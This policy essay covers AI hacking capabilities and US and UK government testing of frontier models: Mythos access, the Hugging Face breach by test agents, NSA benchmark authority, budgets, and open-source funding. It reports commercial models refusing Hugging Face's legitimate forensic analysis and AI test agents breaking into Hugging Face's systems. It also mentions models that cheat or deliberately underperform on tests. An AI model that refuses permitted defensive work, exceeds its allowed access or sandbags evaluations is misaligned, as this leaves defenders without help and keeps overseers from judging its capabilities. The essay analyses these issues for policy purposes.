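Participants initially had to keep even their findings confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes criticism that this left smaller organizations exposed. Quartz (2026) reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in May that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic then let participants share findings with outsiders if they followed responsible disclosure practices. Financial regulators had privately pressed for something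 similar, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

Sharing the findings didn't remove the competitive advantage of early access. A software company in the program can repair its products before its rivals know what is wrong with theirs, and a security firm can sell services that others can't match. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that governments, intelligence agencies and banks were all seeking access. A private company was therefore choosing among them. Published admission criteria would make those choices easier to defend, but they wouldn't remove the advantage, because a restricted program has to exclude some competitors.

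### Refusals in an emergency

Defenders outside such programs have to use models that may refuse to help them. In July 2026, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use AI to go through about 17,600 of the intruders' actions and reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face said, according to Aspen Digital, that the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for forensic analysis. Radware says Hugging Face first tried Claude Opus and Fable, and that they treated studying the exploit as if it were launching one. Hugging Face then moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers.

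This is one company's experience, and Hugging Face had the staff and machines to switch models quickly, which a hospital probably wouldn't have. Verified access could prevent such refusals, but only if the defender has applied before the attack, since a developer can't easily check who is asking during a break-in. Developers could approve hospitals and utilities in advance for incident response, even if those organizations never get access to a model's full offensive abilities.

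### How much open-weight models undo

When a model refused their requests, Hugging Face and Madhavapeddy switched to another, and an attacker can do the same. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the strongest models by only four to seven months, according to Aspen Digital. Restricting the best model therefore gives defenders a head start of perhaps half a year.

Mozilla used that time well, but many of the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned didn't have enough people to do the same.

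Moonshot tried to weaken the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the improvement probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which no company would want to remove.

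At the lower score, the model still fails twice as often, on 19 percent of tasks instead of 9.5 percent. But an attacker could make up for some of those failures by trying again. Because Moonshot published the weights on November 4, a capable group could also train the missing knowledge back in. Defenders who use the model as released get the weaker version too.

Aspen Digital concludes that restrictions are losing their effect and that the US government should focus on providing critical infrastructure operators with AI tools and people who can check the tools' output. The recommendation seems right, but the claim about restrictions goes somewhat too far, because the strongest closed models still find and exploit flaws that open ones can't. A few months' delay is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, though it mostly postpones the problem for organizations that are slow to do so.

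### Publishing test results

A developer or government can also keep a model's test results to itself. In June 2026, reports emerged that the American testing center, then called CAISI, had been told to stop publishing its findings on leading AI models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 30 letter to two White House officials, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and noted that CAISI's earlier work had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

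Any halt was partial or short, since CAISI and its British counterpart published their Kimi K3 assessment on July 23.

The present rule is only partly public. President Trump's order of June 2 set up a classified process for measuring advanced models' hacking ability. According to Budd's letter, the NSA director decides when to share those assessments with AI developers and researchers. There doesn't seem to be a published rule for the testing center's unclassified work. The Kimi assessment shows that the center can publish detailed results on a Chinese open-weight model, but it's weaker evidence of what would happen after a worrying test of an unreleased American model.

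Officials have some good reasons for secrecy. Criminals can learn from a detailed report which model is best at each kind of attack. Publishing the test tasks could let later models train on the answers. Companies might be less willing to hand over unreleased models if a bad result could appear in the news. And the Cyber Grand Challenge showed that a rival government may respond to a public demonstration by building its own version.

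Most of these reasons for secrecy apply more to the tasks and the records of each attempt than to the scores. Attackers can test an open-weight model, so hiding its score mainly keeps defenders uninformed. They can't use a model that its developer keeps private, so its score helps them little, although it might encourage someone to steal the model. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, such as a token budget that was too small or a grader that marked correct answers wrong. Without it, the public has to rely on what the developer says about its own product.

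A testing center could publish the scores, the number of attempts, the budget and the defenses the model faced, while keeping the tasks private until it retires them. The Kimi assessment included much of this information. It appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Four days is too little time for a water utility to patch its pump controller, but enough to check whether the controller is reachable from the internet.

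## Can one government fund hacking tools and judge AI safety?

In June 2026 President Trump gave the director of the NSA, an agency that breaks into foreign computers, the final say on which AI models have dangerous hacking abilities. Until then CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), a civilian center at NIST with a budget of about $10 million, was responsible for the government's tests of leading models. The NSA's experience could improve the tests. But the agency also wants to use the models it judges, and the public can't see its test or the results.

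### The published budgets

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked Congress for $20.5 billion for "cyberspace activities" in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, divides the total into operations, cybersecurity and research. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) gives the same breakdown for the previous year. The CISA figures come from AFCEA, a military communications association.

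*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts CAISI's 2026 budget at $10 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million.

| Purpose | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027, requested | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military cyberspace operations | $5.4 billion (requested) | $7.7 billion | Mixes offense and defense |
| Military cybersecurity | $9.1 billion (requested) | $12.1 billion | Mostly for the Pentagon's own systems and suppliers |
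| Military cyber research | $612 million (requested) | $633 million | No separate figure for automated flaw-finding |
| CISA | About $2.9 billion | $2.49 billion | Documents disagree on the size of the cut |
| CAISI | $10 million to $11 million | $28 million | Includes tests for biological and chemical risks |
| Open-source maintenance | No separate figure | No separate figure | Any grants are scattered across agencies |

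Outsiders can't tell how much of the $7.7 billion operations budget pays for offense. The Congressional Research Service lists offensive and defensive operations, training and the development of new capabilities under the same heading, and notes that the details may be in a classified annex. Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, would get $4.1 billion. The NSA would share the other $3.6 billion with the Defense Intelligence Agency and the rest of the military, but its full budget is secret.

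The published budget figures for research are also incomplete. DARPA announced the prizes for its AI Cyber Challenge, but the figures don't show what the NSA or Cyber Command spends on similar tools.

The government plans to spend 275 times as much on military cyberspace operations as on CAISI. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since operations need thousands of people and testing models doesn't. Cyber Command's AI budget is a fairer comparison. *Massive AI budget hike signals Pentagon shift to more offensive cyber missions* reports that it would rise from $5 million to $138 million, about five times CAISI's requested budget. CAISI would still do well compared with the rest of NIST, whose laboratory budget the administration wants to cut by 14 percent.

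Budget documents put the proposed cut to CISA at either $707 million or $361 million. CyberScoop suggests that the figures start from different baselines because Congress hadn't yet passed the 2026 homeland security budget. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had already lost about a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025, though its acting director had told employees of plans to hire. Meanwhile, Trump's June order gave CISA the added duty of helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

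Britain's published figures are older and cover different periods. The government gave the AI Security Institute's forerunner £100 million in 2023. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, with about £15 million from the government and its partners for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. In its 2022 national cyber strategy, the government promised £2.6 billion over three years, but that included replacing old government computers. Britain publishes a combined budget for its three main intelligence agencies without showing GCHQ's share, so outsiders cannot compare the institute's budget with what Britain spends on hacking.

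### The NSA's decision

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

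The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before the trusted partners get access, so the public may have to wait longer. Section 3 doesn't let the government require a license for new models.

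Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft that asked for 90 days. David Sacks, who advised him on AI, said the change to 30 days would let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The article also quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that only part of the system is voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over a model, but the NSA can still declare it covered, using a benchmark the developer can't see or contest.

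Thirty days is a short head start for defenders. Lohn and Jackson's curve implies that only about a fifth of machines would have a fix by day 30, even if the software maker fixed the flaw on the first day. The trusted partners' early access adds some time, but the order doesn't specify how much.

The White House said on August 3 that the framework was complete but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and that outsiders had expected to see the details. Officials showed the framework to a group of AI companies on August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs objected to the secrecy.

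The known details come from people who attended the White House meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

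The framework leaves out open-weight models, but officials told companies they were considering adding them, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross publicly promoted American open models (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). The administration argues that open models cut costs and let organizations use AI without sending sensitive data to another company.

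Those are good reasons to support open models but not to skip testing them. Early testing matters most for an open-weight model, because its developer can't take the model back after release. CAISI and its British counterpart showed that such testing is possible when they published their Kimi K3 assessment before the deadline for releasing the weights.

### Who got Mythos

The NSA started using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model, well before CISA did. The NSA was using it by April 19, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced it, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut off Anthropic at the time. It had labeled the company a supply-chain risk because Anthropic wouldn't relax some of its limits on military use.

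Two days later, CISA still didn't have the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), though Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. CISA got full access only around June 10, nine weeks after the announcement. Even then, it had no clear guidance from the White House on using the model, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

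The delay doesn't prove that the government put offense first, because Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos and the NSA also protects military and classified networks. But CISA, which advises hospitals and water systems, spent those nine weeks without the tool that the industries it serves were most worried about.

The NSA's access wasn't guaranteed either. In June the administration put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites a US official who said those parts included red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

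In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a version inside a government system, or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model.

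### Why attackers could make good testers

People who break into defended networks know which parts of an attack are hard. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks have no active defenders, but the NSA could build a test around the defenses its own hackers have had to get past. It could also include what it has secretly learned about how Chinese or Russian hackers work.

A classified test might also stay useful for longer, because developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen. Tillipman (2026) opposes the NSA's role but accepts this argument in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*. She writes that developers would almost immediately game a test whose prompts and attack methods were public, and that hacking ability is the "NSA's lane".

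Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's top official for cyber policy, told a House committee in April that a "purely defensive posture" was no longer enough. In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026), she called for the military to use the most advanced AI across all its cyber operations. If she is right that countries which adopt AI early will gain a lasting advantage, the military's hackers need to learn quickly what each new model can do. Testing is one way to find out, though Sutton wasn't discussing who should test models.

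The red teams are evidence that the same skills can help defense. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an exercise to test internal networks. On either account, the NSA was using a model's hacking ability to find weaknesses in American systems before an enemy did.

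### From testing to using

According to Defense One, the New York Times reported in August that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This isn't improper, since spying on those countries is the agency's job. But the NSA has a reason to want a broad definition of a covered model, because developers may hand over covered models early.

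A test can also turn up real flaws, such as the two zero-days found in OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra. If the NSA had run the same test, officials could have used the equities process to keep those flaws secret for a time. The order has no separate rule for flaws that a model finds during a test.

The order requires the framework to protect developers' secrets and to limit how the government uses their models. The framework may therefore already forbid the NSA from spying with a model it received for testing, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the text.

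### When voluntary testing becomes a condition of sale

Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts, thinks the testing program could become compulsory without a new law. The government is a very large customer, and its agencies mostly can't judge a model's hacking ability themselves, so they are likely to prefer a developer whose model has been through the NSA's process.

Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and adds five points for taking part in the testing program. A company that scores 84 but didn't take part would lose to one that did and scored 82 before the extra points. After a few losses like that, most companies would volunteer. Tillipman expects the advantage to become a minimum requirement over time, as happened with FedRAMP, a security review for cloud services that began as guidance and became, in practice, a condition for selling them to federal agencies. Developers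 who never deal with the government could also be pressured to take part, because contractors would demand it of their suppliers.

This is a forecast, and Tillipman cites no contract that already includes such a preference. But companies have seen that a dispute with the government can hurt them. After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the government ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, though a court temporarily blocked both measures. Within days of Trump's June order, OpenAI said it would comply.

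Compulsory testing of models this capable may well be a good thing. But when the government requires it through contracts, Congress never votes on the rules, and a company that loses a sale because of a classified score may have no way to challenge it.

### Results nobody can check

Public tests of hacking ability have had mistakes too, such as token budgets that were too small, but outsiders could find them because the testers published their methods. A similar mistake in the NSA's benchmark might go unnoticed for years, and the agency might clear a dangerous model or flag a harmless one.

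The Warner story shows what can happen when results aren't published. One of the most alarming public claims about Mythos came from a senator's recollection of a private conversation, and an anonymous official disputed it through a journalist. Businesses deciding how urgently to patch couldn't find out who was right.

Secrecy could also make companies less willing to report unpatched flaws to Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse, because the NSA might use them. There is no public evidence that any company has withheld flaws for this reason, but one that did would have little incentive to announce it.

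### Britain's division of labor

In Britain, GCHQ handles both spying and civilian cyber defense, while a separate body, the science department's AI Security Institute, tests models. The United States separates civilian cyber defense from spying, but its spy agency decides which models are covered.

The British arrangement has let the institute publish models' scores, estimates of how fast the models are improving, and an account of how agents in its own tests attacked real organizations. An intelligence agency would probably have been slower to admit that failure.

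The separation isn't complete, though. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, so a spy agency can still get a model through a civilian tester. The institute also answers to ministers, who could change what it publishes.

A separate office provides little protection, as CAISI's experience shows. CAISI is also outside the intelligence agencies, and by May it had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The administration still gave the most important decision to the NSA a month later, and reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing for a time.

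### Separate agencies, limits and audits

Tillipman proposes that CAISI write public testing standards and let approved outside firms run the tests. The NSA would contribute its knowledge of threats in a confidential annex. Developers and courts could then see what counts as a covered model without seeing the test tasks.

CAISI would need more money for this. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. At that price, CAISI's 2026 budget would cover fewer than 30 investigations, even if it spent nothing on staff. Developers might provide free access, as OpenAI did, but then CAISI would depend on the companies it was judging.

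Using several outside firms also gives thieves more chances to steal an unreleased model. If each firm had a 2 percent chance of a theft per year, ten firms would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the models on their own servers and letting testers use them remotely.

A cheaper option would be for the government to promise to use models it receives for testing only for that purpose, and to report every flaw testing finds to the software's maintainer. The NSA could still buy access for spying, on terms the developer accepts. The logs that the framework reportedly requires would help enforce this promise, but they wouldn't show whether a tester had told a colleague about a flaw.

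An independent audit seems the most practical remedy, because it doesn't require moving the job out of the NSA. The order doesn't provide for one, and it gives nobody a right to challenge a decision in court. An auditor with a security clearance could rerun a sample of the tests, look for errors in the grading, and publish whether the results held up. Congress could give this work to the Government Accountability Office. The auditors would need to be able to catch a model that cheats or deliberately does badly on the tests, and few people have that skill.

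### Paying for repair

None of these remedies would fix a software flaw. The grant clause in Trump's order covers developers of flaw-finding tools but not the maintainers who have to fix what those tools find.

After the PHP flaws in October, Quintin (2026) wrote *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He writes that much of the web depends on a few volunteers working in their free time, and he wants corporations to contribute both money and people. This is fair because companies profit from the software, but each can wait for the others to pay, which is a standard argument for using public money.

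The German government started the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2021, and the fund has supported the maintainers of Log4j, the open source Java component in which a severe flaw was found that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Digital Technology Fund to secure and sustain open source software* proposes something similar for the United States. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* asks for at least €350 million from the EU's next long-term budget, and says that even this wouldn't meet the need. GitHub wants companies and governments to pay into one fund, so that overworked maintainers don't have to research many.

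*An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) found that neither security nor the projects' long-term survival fully explained which projects received grants from OpenSSF and the German agency that runs the fund. A fund meant to reduce the backlog of AI-found flaws would need to state that goal in its rules and count how many flaws get fixed.

One percent of the $7.7 billion requested for the military's cyberspace operations, or $77 million, could pay about 500 maintainers $150,000 a year each. If checking and fixing a flaw took one working day, they could handle about 110,000 flaws a year, more than the CVE catalogue had gained in 2026 by mid-November. If it took a week, they could handle about 22,000. The real number is uncertain, partly because much of the catalogue concerns commercial software. Newcomers also need months to learn a large project, so it would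 be best to start by paying the people who already maintain the code.

A maintainers' fund also wouldn't get the fix onto the water utility's pump controller. The utility might ask CISA for help, but the administration wants to cut the account that pays for CISA's day-to-day work from $2.38 billion to $2.02 billion.
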